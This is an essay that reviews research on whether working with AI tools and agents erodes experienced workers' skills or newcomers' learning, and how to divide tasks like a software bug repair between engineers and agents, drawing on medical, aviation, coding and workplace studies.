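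The researchers grouped the doctors by their detection rates before the AI arrived, counting 25% or more as high. They then tracked the results with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way after each success and the other way after each failure, so a lasting change in performance changes the slope of its graph. In examinations without AI, the doctors with high initial rates improved over the three years, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

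*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI system were among its authors. The editorial wrongly says the loss in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues reported no such pattern, and all their endoscopists were highly experienced.

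#### The argument over cancers

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more dangerous growths in the rooms without AI. High-grade adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% there and 3.0% in the rooms with AI. For invasive cancer, the figures were 1.8% and 0.7%. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths.

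*Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) gives the underlying counts, which make the first of these differences look much smaller. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, or 3.4% and 3.1% as a share of the 2,356 patients in each group. The published percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found. If so, the AI lowered the percentage of dangerous growths partly by helping doctors find more harmless ones.

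Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. Okumura's group replies that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so a doctor would be unlikely to need AI to see them. They think the patients probably differed in a way the matching missed. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the rest of their study, which relies on the same matching.

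Henry and East's argument is about how AI affects doctors while they are using it, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. If anything, doctors who find more cancers without AI have kept the part of the skill that matters most. But the exchange shows that a detection rate can mislead, because a doctor may score well by finding many tiny growths. Nobody yet knows whether finding the extra growths that AI detects prevents cancer.

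#### Why the two studies might differ

The Polish study looks for a sudden change when AI arrives, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. In a study lasting three years, one unusual winter matters less, but gradual improvement among the doctors, from better equipment or more feedback for example, could hide a loss caused by AI. The Japanese group concedes that its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate AI's direct effects from skills the doctors gained by using it.

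Both studies could also be right, because doctors might become lazier in the first three months but improve over three years. When the system marks a growth they overlooked, they can immediately look at the spot and learn from what they missed. This would fit the Japanese result for doctors with high initial rates, but not the lack of improvement among the others. It is a guess, since neither research team tested the same doctors at both stages.

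Doctors in both studies regularly examined patients without AI, so neither study tested a doctor who had used AI for every patient for years and then had to work without it. An engineer whose agent writes every change practises writing code unaided only if she or her employer arranges it.

### Fear of losing skills

In a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports these figures alongside the Polish study and writes that the fear might be justified. However, the survey measured worry, which may not match actual skill loss.

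The airline pilots' results are a reason to be careful with self-reports of practice. Most pilots said they never practised flying fully by hand, yet they did it fairly well. Those who said they sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that this practice covered only a few familiar faults.

Lenharo also describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues followed accountants who had relied on accounting software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is probably the closest of these cases to office work with agents, since the work was mental, the people were experienced and the software had been doing the tasks for them. But the study covers only one group of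 accountants and doesn't show how quickly they could have relearned the tasks.

Lenharo cites a randomized trial by Anthropic in which software engineers who used an AI assistant learned less from a coding task. The trial didn't measure whether they had become worse at anything they could already do, though the article's subtitle presents it as evidence that AI degrades software engineers' abilities.

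To test whether skills decay, researchers would ask engineers who have delegated their coding for a year or two to make a repair by hand, then compare the result with the engineers' own earlier work. They would also need similar engineers who had kept coding, because programs change and people get older, which could also affect the results. Without the earlier work, the researchers would have the same problem as Casner and colleagues, who could see errors but couldn't tell how many were new.

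### From help with a step to losing the whole step

The AI in the colonoscopy studies helps with one part of a step. The doctor still steers the camera, looks at the screen, and decides what to remove. An agent that writes a change to the billing program does the whole step, so the engineer loses much more practice than the doctors did. Unlike them, she may also get no immediate feedback on what she would have missed. Both differences suggest that she would lose more skill, but the colonoscopy figures don't show how much, because a fall of six percentage points in spotting growths doesn't convert into a number of programming errors.

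The evidence from pilots and accountants applies better, because the navigation computer and the accounting software also took over complete steps. Both cases suggest that experienced people can lose mental skills they don't use. They provide less evidence about the skills that the engineer still uses in every repair, such as finding the cause.

How much an experienced worker's rustiness matters depends on where she needs the skill. Suppose she handles 200 repairs a year and the agent fails to write an acceptable change in 10 of them. She writes those 10 herself, and because she is out of practice, each takes 90 minutes instead of 60, which adds five hours a year. The agent's other 190 changes save her 190 hours, so if she needs the skill only as a backup for the agent, she can be quite rusty and still save time overall.

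She loses more time if writing code had also kept her good at other steps. If she now needs 10 more minutes to find each cause because she knows the program less well, she loses another 33 hours a year. If she also misses two faulty changes that she would once have caught, and each takes the company 60 hours to fix, the total loss is about 158 hours. That cancels most of the saving, even though she rarely had to write any code. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of how well she writes code by hand would miss most of the possible damage. A company would learn more by hiding known faults in some of the changes she reviews, once before she hands over the coding and again a year later, and counting how many she finds.

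## Can newcomers learn the hard steps without doing the easy ones?

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. A software company that adopts agents similarly relies on engineers who wrote code for years. Those engineers risk losing a skill they already have. A graduate who joins next year may never write a change to the billing program by hand, yet she will still have to learn to find the cause of a fault.

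How serious it is for newcomers to lose the easy steps to AI agents depends on whether doing those steps teaches people to do the hard ones. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes how most people have learned their jobs by watching an expert, helping with the easier work, and moving on to harder and riskier tasks under close supervision. But they may have learned in this order only because there was easy work and someone had to do it.

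Doing the easy steps could help a newcomer in two ways. Writing a change may teach her how the billing code fits together, which she needs to know when she looks for the cause of a problem. Or it may teach her little, but keep her working beside an engineer who finds causes and give that engineer reason to trust her to find one. If she needs the knowledge, she has to write code or do something that demands as much thought. If she mainly needs to work with the engineer, the company could arrange that without having her write changes.

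An easy step is also different from an easy case. Some faults take two minutes to find, and a newcomer could practise finding them without ever writing a change. She gets all of these easy cases under the original split of the billing repair, but loses them when the agent learns to find the easy causes too.

A company could test the assumption directly by having a random half of its new engineers write changes for some months while agents write them for the other half. It could then compare how well the two groups find causes on their own. The closest evidence comes from much shorter experiments and from workplaces where newcomers lost practice for other reasons.

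### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial that Lenharo cites. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct answer on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it. In the billing repair, writing code is one of the easy steps and finding the cause is the hardest,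 so this is a small test of whether writing code teaches people to find what is wrong with it.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished.

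The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The median programmer had three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material the quiz tested. The breakdown by question type is weaker evidence than the overall gap, because Shen and Tamkin didn't plan it in advance and each type had only a few questions.

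Some of the work the assistant removed was not instructive. In a pilot, people without AI lost time on Python's rules for formatting text, which have nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these rules before the main trial. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so doing an easy step mechanically doesn't seem to teach much.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted most of those with the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

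| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
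| Had it find errors or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The table suggests that people can let AI write the code and still learn as much as those who write it themselves, provided they then study it. But the top score comes from only two people, and everyone chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might learn well with any tool. The people in the bottom row handed over the hard step, took the longest and learned the least, but they may have been struggling from the start.

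The people who had the assistant write everything most resemble users of an AI agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, since the user doesn't even have to work out what to ask. This is plausible for someone who never looks at the code. But the participants took the quiz right after an exercise they had been told to finish as fast as they could, and none of them needed Trio for their job. A newcomer who will be responsible for the billing program next month has a better reason to study what the agent wrote.

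### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that hints

Assigning people different tools avoids the problem that users choose their own habits. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the three groups. One practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional materials.

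Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% during practice, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students then had to work without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm.

These percentages are relative to the control group. If its students had scored 40 out of 100 both in practice and later, GPT Base students would have scored 59 in practice and 33 on their own. GPT Tutor students would have scored 91 in practice and slightly below 40 on their own. Anyone judging them by their practice scores would have overestimated what they could do without the tutor. A manager who judges a new engineer by the work she produces with an agent could make a similar mistake.

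Bastani and colleagues describe students using GPT-4 as a "crutch", and their comparison is good evidence that a tool's design affects how much people learn from it. But GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' input, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Hints are also easier to put up with at school, where practice problems exist only for learning, than at work, where an engineer whose customers are being charged twice will want the answer.

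### Giving up sooner

A newcomer looking for the cause of a fault needs persistence as well as knowledge. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested both in three randomized experiments with US adults, who solved fraction problems or answered reading questions online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

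| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI before / never had AI | Skipped: had AI before / never had AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The top row probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet this requirement by copying. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment, they screened people with a pretest that everyone took unaided, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also shrank, and chance could easily explain the rest.

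A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the skip rate and the solve rate overlap. In the reading experiment, people who had lost access to the AI correctly answered about 83% of the questions they attempted, compared with 90% for the others. So roughly half of the 13-point gap remains when skipped questions are excluded.

Ten minutes with an AI is very unlikely to have made these adults forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers. They tested people immediately afterward and leave open whether that feeling fades within hours or builds up in someone who uses AI every day. Their experiments are therefore more relevant to effort than to skill formation, though a newcomer who gives up on every difficult fault and returns it to the agent won't learn much about finding causes.

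In the repeat experiment, people also reported how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because the 11-point difference could come from the kind of person who asks for them, or from chance. Among people who had done all the problems themselves, the 37 who had an assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. That 12-point difference must come from the kind of person who ignores an assistant, or from chance, even though the pretest had found no significant difference. Some of the large differences between Shen and Tamkin's six groups could have the same source.

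### Support workers whose assistant broke down

The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from a workplace study, *Generative AI at Work*. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer-support workers during chats, leaving the workers to decide what to send. Across 5,172 workers, they estimate that the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. The newest workers gained most. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well on many measures as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

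Workers could have just been copying the assistant's suggestions, so Brynjolfsson and his coauthors looked at what happened when the assistant failed. Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One happened on 10 September 2020, when an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take. If workers had only been copying, their chats during outages should have taken as long as they did before the assistant arrived. In outages about a month after they got the assistant, workers were hardly faster than before. After three months they were faster, even with no suggestions on the screen, but only if they had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

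During outages, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before adoption. When the assistant was working, they were only 10% to 15% shorter. This is odd, because losing help should not make people faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond point out that outages were rare and not random, so customers may have been asking different questions at those times. The estimates are also noisy, and the researchers had no record of whether the worker solved the problem in each chat, so the shorter chats may have been worse ones.

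Gains from AI don't always last once people lose access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI to do data science. The consultants could no longer do this work without the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an "exoskeleton".

Even if the support workers did learn, their experience doesn't contradict the assumption about easy steps, because the assistant didn't take any steps away. Workers still read each suggestion, used 38% of them on average, and saw how the customer reacted. Before they had the assistant, their training consisted of short weekly sessions in which a manager might tell them to be quicker without explaining how. The assistant gave them a steady supply of examples. If an AI agent handled whole chats by itself, newcomers wouldn't see those examples or deal with customers.

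### Surgeons who no longer need a trainee's hands

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years comparing how trainees learned traditional and robotic surgery at five hospitals, and interviewed people at 13 teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, trainees learned by gradually taking a larger part in operations. Beane reports that this method failed in robotic surgery, where only a minority became competent.

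A surgeon operating through a large incision needs help from trainees throughout. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can do most of the operation from a console. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane estimated that trainees at the hospitals he studied spent a tenth to a twentieth as much time operating in robotic surgery as in traditional surgery, and mostly watched on a screen. He had seen an expert remove lymph nodes in ten minutes and a trainee take forty, which helps explain why many surgeons kept the controls.

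The surgeon controls the robot's movements in these operations, so nothing is automated, and Beane's fieldwork is evidence about trainees' access to practice. The trainees lost their practice because the expert could manage without them, and agents can have the same effect in an office. Suppose a change would take an engineer 60 minutes to write. If she gives it to a junior colleague and spends 20 minutes explaining and checking, she saves 40 minutes and the junior gets a lesson. If an agent can write the change and she needs only 10 minutes to check it, giving the work to the junior takes her 10 minutes longer than using the agent, so someone has to decide whether the lesson is worth the extra time.

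Easy steps alone may also teach very little. Beane describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank where senior partners valued companies with the help of algorithms. Junior analysts kept the easy step of pulling raw financial reports and passing them on, and found it harder to learn how to value a company. In one group, juniors and partners ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made hard-to-catch mistakes, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that the bank's software packages sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart.

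Watching newcomers do the easy steps may still help a teacher decide whom to trust with the hard ones. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* found that senior trainees did 15% or 23% of the operation, depending on the measure. Junior trainees did very little, mainly simpler parts such as dividing a ligament. Trainees in their seventh year did more of a risky artery dissection than those in their sixth. The researchers guess that surgeons had gained confidence in them on simpler parts, but the seventh-year trainees also had more experience at the console.

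The trainees in Beane's study who did become competent found ways to attempt difficult work. Some joined departments whose surgeons were less skilled with the robot and so more willing to let them operate. They also specialized early and got less general training. Beane warns that such practices can cause waste and even harm. The trainees who used them may also have been unusually determined people who would have learned under any system.

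A second console lets a surgeon pass control to a trainee and take it back. In the hospitals Beane studied, it didn't noticeably increase trainees' time at the controls. A later review, *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which gynecological surgery trainees did significantly more steps of an operation with two consoles than with one. The second console makes it easier to share control, but the surgeon still has to hand it over.

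### Who tries first, and what happens next

The experiments and the outage data seem to conflict on whether people learn from AI. They differ in who attempted the step first, what the learner found out afterwards, and when the researchers measured the skill.

| Tool | Who made the first attempt | What the learner saw next | When people worked without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin's coding assistant | Learner or AI, as the learner chose | Whether the code ran | Straight after one session | Worse |
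| GPT Base | AI, if asked | An answer | After access ended | Worse |
| GPT Tutor | Student | A hint | After access ended | Nearly the same |
| Liu and colleagues' assistant | AI, if asked | The solution, if their answer was wrong | Straight after 10 to 15 minutes | Worse |
| Customer-support assistant | AI | The customer's reply | In outages, after months of use | Faster |

Most of these results fit the idea that people learn more if they try first. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also cite Kumar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that students learned more when they attempted a mathematics problem before seeing an AI's answer. The support workers are the exception, since they saw the suggestion first and those who followed suggestions most closely improved most. This may be because a good way to calm one angry customer also works on the next, so workers can learn it by copying it, while the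 answer to one fraction problem doesn't help a student solve another.

Finding the cause of a fault is more like solving fractions. A newcomer who reads an agent's report that a time-zone setting caused the double charge doesn't learn how to find a different cause next week. She might learn this by reading the log of the agent's search, and she would probably learn more from the log if she looked for the cause herself first.

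Feedback helps most when it concerns something the learner decided. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. But people who copied correct answers from the AI rarely saw these solutions, and they learned nothing about their own reasoning from finding out that the AI was right. The support workers had at least chosen which suggestion to send. Bainbridge similarly wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". An agent that tests and corrects its own code before showing it to anyone removes the errors from which Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned the most.

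Immediate tests can't show how long a difference will last. If none of Shen and Tamkin's programmers use Trio again, they may all forget it, which would close the gap. If they use it at work, those who understood it better may pull further ahead. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses.

The outage data don't settle the question either. The workers had been using the assistant for three months, and many had probably seen its suggestions earlier the same day. Nobody tested them after a long spell without it. But the data do give a reason not to judge a newcomer's progress too early. After one month with the assistant, the support workers showed almost no learning when it was unavailable, and an hour-long trial would have missed what they could do after three months.

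## Do the remaining steps form a coherent task?

The engineer could be skilled at each of her remaining steps and still have a badly designed job. In the original split of the billing repair, she learns most of what she needs to choose the remedy by finding the cause. But when she decides whether to release the fix, she has to judge a change she has never seen, because the agent wrote and tested it while she was doing something else.

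In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, the engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett describe a person's functions as coherent when the functions draw on shared information and knowledge, and the person can see how they serve the goal of the work and adapt them as conditions change. They warn that if leftover functions don't fit together, people can't coordinate their search for information or adjust what they do to get a better result.

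A team can test a proposed split with four questions:

- Does the person have the information that each step needs?
- How often does the work come back to the person?
- Does the person answer for results that the agent determines?
- Do the person's steps draw on the same knowledge?

The table applies these questions to three splits of the billing repair. In all of them, the company holds the engineer responsible for the whole repair.

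| | Agent reproduces the fault, writes the change and tests it | Agent finds the cause, chooses the remedy and writes the change | Agent does everything except decide on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must learn from the agent's records | What the fault looked like, how the change works | What the cause was, how the change works | All of this, and what the tests cover |
| Times the agent hands her the work | 2 | 1 | 1 |
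| Steps she answers for but doesn't do | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Knowledge her steps share | How the billing code works | What a correct bill looks like | She has only one step |

No split is best on every question. If the engineer makes only the release decision, her steps can't conflict with each other, but she has the most to find out and the most to answer for.

Feigh and Pritchett distinguish authority (who carries out a function) from responsibility (who answers for the outcome). People usually consider both when they divide work among themselves. When designers assign a function to a machine, they often ask only whether it can carry out the function in expected conditions, while a person remains responsible. That person must then either take on the extra task of checking the machine's work or trust it without good grounds.

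### Four ways to fly an approach

Pritchett and Feigh worked with So-Young Kim to turn such questions into measurements. *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation* presents a way to simulate the work and the coordination that splitting it adds. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* defines measures for eight common problems, including incoherence, excessive workload and automation that interrupts people. Johnson's report to NASA on the project, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, describes how the researchers applied the measures to a simulated airliner descending towards Los Angeles.

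They compared four ways of splitting the work. In the highly automated split, which was not yet in use, air traffic controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer. In the mostly automated split, the pilot receives the instructions and enters them. In the mixed split, the computer follows the route while the pilot sets targets for altitude and speed. In the mostly manual split, the pilot sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot only holds them.

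To measure coherence, the researchers broke the work into 21 functions, from broad goals such as landing safely to details such as controlling airspeed. They counted the functions that belonged entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation.

| Split | Functions belonging entirely to one party | Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | Interruptions of checklists and briefings per flight |
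|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highly automated | 14 of 21 (67%) | 3 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 15 of 21 (71%) | 2 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 16 of 21 (76%) | 0 | 1.03 |

The highly automated split, which comes closest to the leftover principle, was less coherent than the mostly automated one. Johnson explains that the automation received the controllers' instructions because it was able to, but the pilot still had to do related jobs such as changing radio frequencies. As a result, neither handled all of the communication. This is an example of the problem Feigh and Pritchett describe, although the difference is only one function out of 21.

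The mostly manual split was the most coherent, but it was not the best on every measure. Its automation interrupted the pilot more than five times as often as the automation in the highly automated split. When controllers ordered the descent late, the two splits with more manual work led to fewer violations of air traffic restrictions, but the two with more automation led to fewer when there was an unexpected tailwind.

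The pilot also had about as many actions in the highly automated split as in the mostly manual one, but more of them were monitoring. Johnson points out that taking a function from people can create work, because they may have to look up information they used to get from doing it. The engineer who no longer reproduces the fault has this problem.

The simulated pilots were programs, so these results are better evidence about the structure of each split than about human behavior. For example, overloaded pilots mostly dropped monitoring first, but only because the researchers had given it a low priority. The zero in the table also depends on the assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for its own basic control of heading and speed.

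Johnson acknowledges that the coherence percentages depend on how the modeler groups the functions. In the billing repair, suppose a team groups its six steps into diagnosis (reproducing the fault and finding the cause), repair (choosing the remedy and writing the change) and release (testing and deciding). The six steps, three groups and overall goal make ten functions. The original split scores 60%, and the other two score 80%. If the team moves testing into the repair group, the split that leaves the engineer only the release decision rises to 90%, and the one that has her reproduce the fault and run the tests falls to 70%. A team could probably find a grouping that gives the answer it wants.

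### Why an agent may take a step that a person does better

Economists have a different reason to care about how steps fit together, which is that checking AI output takes time and skill. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps that must all be completed. A firm can have a worker do a step by hand, which takes time and a certain skill. It can have AI do the step while a worker describes what is needed and checks the result, which may take a different amount of time and skill. Or it can let the AI pass its output straight into the next step, which takes no human time.

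In a chain, the worker checks only the final output. In the model, this check takes the same effort however many steps the chain has, but each added step gives the AI another chance to fail. The firm also loses time whenever work passes from one worker's job to another's, and it chooses the steps, chains and jobs that cost least overall.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why an agent may be given a step that a person does better. A data scientist needs to find data, analyse it and draft a report. Finding the data takes her 10 minutes, and she always gets it right. The agent gets it right 90% of the time, and she would need 15 minutes per attempt to describe the request and check the result. If this were the only step, she should do it herself.

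Suppose the agent already does the analysis and the draft as a chain. The chain succeeds 80% of the time, and each attempt takes 20 minutes of her time. If she asks again after every failure, she needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, or 25 minutes. Finding the data by hand adds 10 minutes, for a total of 35. If the agent finds the data as part of the chain, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but she needs only 20/0.72, or about 28 minutes on average, so the agent should take the step even though she is better at it.

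In general, let h be the minutes she needs to do the extra step by hand, c the minutes each attempt at the chain takes her, s the chain's success rate, and q the agent's success rate on the extra step. Adding the step to the chain saves time if c/(sq) is less than h + c/s, or equivalently if q is greater than c/(c + hs). In this example, the agent has to find the right data more than about 71% of the time for the longer chain to save her time.

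This reasoning conflicts with the comparison principle, which would give the step to the data scientist. It also conflicts with the leftover principle, because an agent may be able to do an isolated step well but take more human time to instruct and check than the step is worth. Demirer, Horton and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, which AI could do as a chain. A tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student, so there is less to gain from handing it to AI.

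The weak point is the assumption that checking takes the same time however long the chain is. If the data scientist found the data herself, she knows that two months are missing. If the agent found it, she has to learn this from the report or by looking at the data. In the example, the advantage of the longer chain disappears if checking it takes 26 minutes per attempt instead of 20. The model also takes the skill needed for checking as given and suggests that a firm might hire a less skilled worker to oversee a chain. That would have been a bad idea in the fruit-fly analysis described earlier, where spotting the error in a plausible number took a biologist's knowledge.

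#### Do automated steps cluster?

To test the theory, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with people's ratings of which tasks suit AI and Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. They had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks AI did tended to be next to each other in that order. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, AI did fewer of those tasks where they were scattered through the order. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of task in occupations where it did the neighboring tasks.

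The first pattern could arise without any chains, since a language model may put similar tasks together and AI tends to do similar tasks about equally well. Comparing the same kind of task across occupations deals with much of this problem, if it accounts for each occupation's overall use of AI. But a person may still work between neighboring tasks that AI does. Someone who has AI analyse data, reads the analysis and then asks AI for a report has used it for two adjacent tasks without creating a chain.

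### Two returns or one long chain

The engineer can use similar arithmetic to decide whether the agent should also find the cause and choose the remedy. Suppose she needs 15 minutes to get back into the work each time it returns to her. In the original split it returns twice, so her 100 minutes become 130. If the agent runs the first five steps as a chain, she needs 65 minutes, 45 to understand the result and 20 to decide on release. But when the chain fails, she does the whole repair by hand, which takes another 240 minutes.

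If p is the share of repairs in which the chain fails, she spends an average of 65 + 240p minutes on each repair. This is less than 130 minutes only if p is below 65/240, or about 27%. If the five steps fail independently and equally often, the agent has to get each step right about 94% of the time to keep p below 27%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | The chain saves time if it fails in fewer than |
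|---|---:|
| None | 27% of repairs |
| Re-entry in the original split takes 5 minutes each time | 19% |
| Re-entry in the original split takes 30 minutes each time | 40% |
| Understanding the chain's result and deciding takes 100 minutes | 13% |
| After a failure, she can reuse the agent's reproduction of the fault | 31% |
| After a failure, she has the agent try again until it succeeds | 50% |

The last row is too optimistic, because an agent that misunderstood the billing rules once may well misunderstand them again. All these figures also assume that the agent never fails in the original split, and any rework there would make the chain look better by comparison.

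They also depend on the engineer recognizing every failure. Suppose the chain fails in 20 of 100 repairs and she misses one of the 20. Even counting the time she spends on the other 19, the chain saves her about 32 hours over the 100 repairs. If the resulting faulty release creates more than 32 hours of work for the company, the chain loses time overall. Under the original split, she is more likely to notice a change that doesn't address the cause, because she found the cause herself.

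### Picking up interrupted work

In 2011 the computer scientists Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. The programmer started coding again within a minute in only about a tenth of the sessions. In most, the programmer looked around the program before making a change. Not all of that time is spent on re-entry after an interruption, because a programmer may look around to plan the next change.

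Interruptions do not always slow people down. In 2008 Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had people answer emails and interrupted some with questions. The interrupted people finished sooner, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. They seem to have made up for the interruptions by working faster. A company that recorded only the engineer's hours could easily miss this added strain.

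*Requirements for effective function allocation* cites research in which interruptions helped people acquire knowledge or make decisions. One study it cites, by Cheri Speier, Joseph Valacich and Iris Vessey in 1999, found that interruptions helped with simple decisions but hurt performance on complex ones. Timing also matters, and colleagues can often sense whether someone is free to talk. Feigh and Pritchett say automation has historically lacked this ability.

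None of this research gives a figure for the engineer's re-entry time. An unfinished email stays as its writer left it, but the agent does another 110 minutes' worth of work on the repair while the engineer is away, so she has to learn what has changed as well as remember what she already knew. On the other hand, she can usually finish what she is doing before she returns.

Developers seem to want some interruptions, but only a few. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. The sample is too small to show much about developers in general, but it suggests that reducing the number of returns to one would not please everyone.

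### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who worked with agents every week. Many divided large tasks into small pieces that they could check separately, rather than building long chains. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

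The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote instructions, listed files it must not delete, agreed on a plan with it, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They rarely watched it work, probably because the pieces of work were small and quick. When one developer tried to redirect an agent partway through, it failed to get back on track, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

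Planning with the agent might also reduce re-entry time. An engineer who has agreed with the agent on which files it will change knows where to look when it returns the work. But planning takes time, which the billing calculation doesn't include. One developer was unsure at what point guiding an agent takes more effort than it saves.

In the interviews, developers described some difficulties with re-entry. Several found code harder to review when they hadn't written it. One wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, but first had to spend quite a while working out the agent's code. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other things.

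Repeated reviews make long chains less attractive. Suppose the agent's change needs two corrections, and after each one the engineer has to catch up from the beginning. This adds 2 × 15 minutes to the original split, for a total of 160, and 2 × 45 minutes to the five-step chain, for a total of 155. The chain then saves only five minutes, and outright failures in more than about 2% of repairs would cancel that saving. She would probably read faster the second time, so this is close to the worst case.

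One developer approved every line of code because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. A division of work that is coherent for the repair may still leave the engineer unable to answer a colleague's question about the code next month. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) mentions designers who would keep people involved throughout and automate no task entirely, so that those people retain a general picture of the whole.

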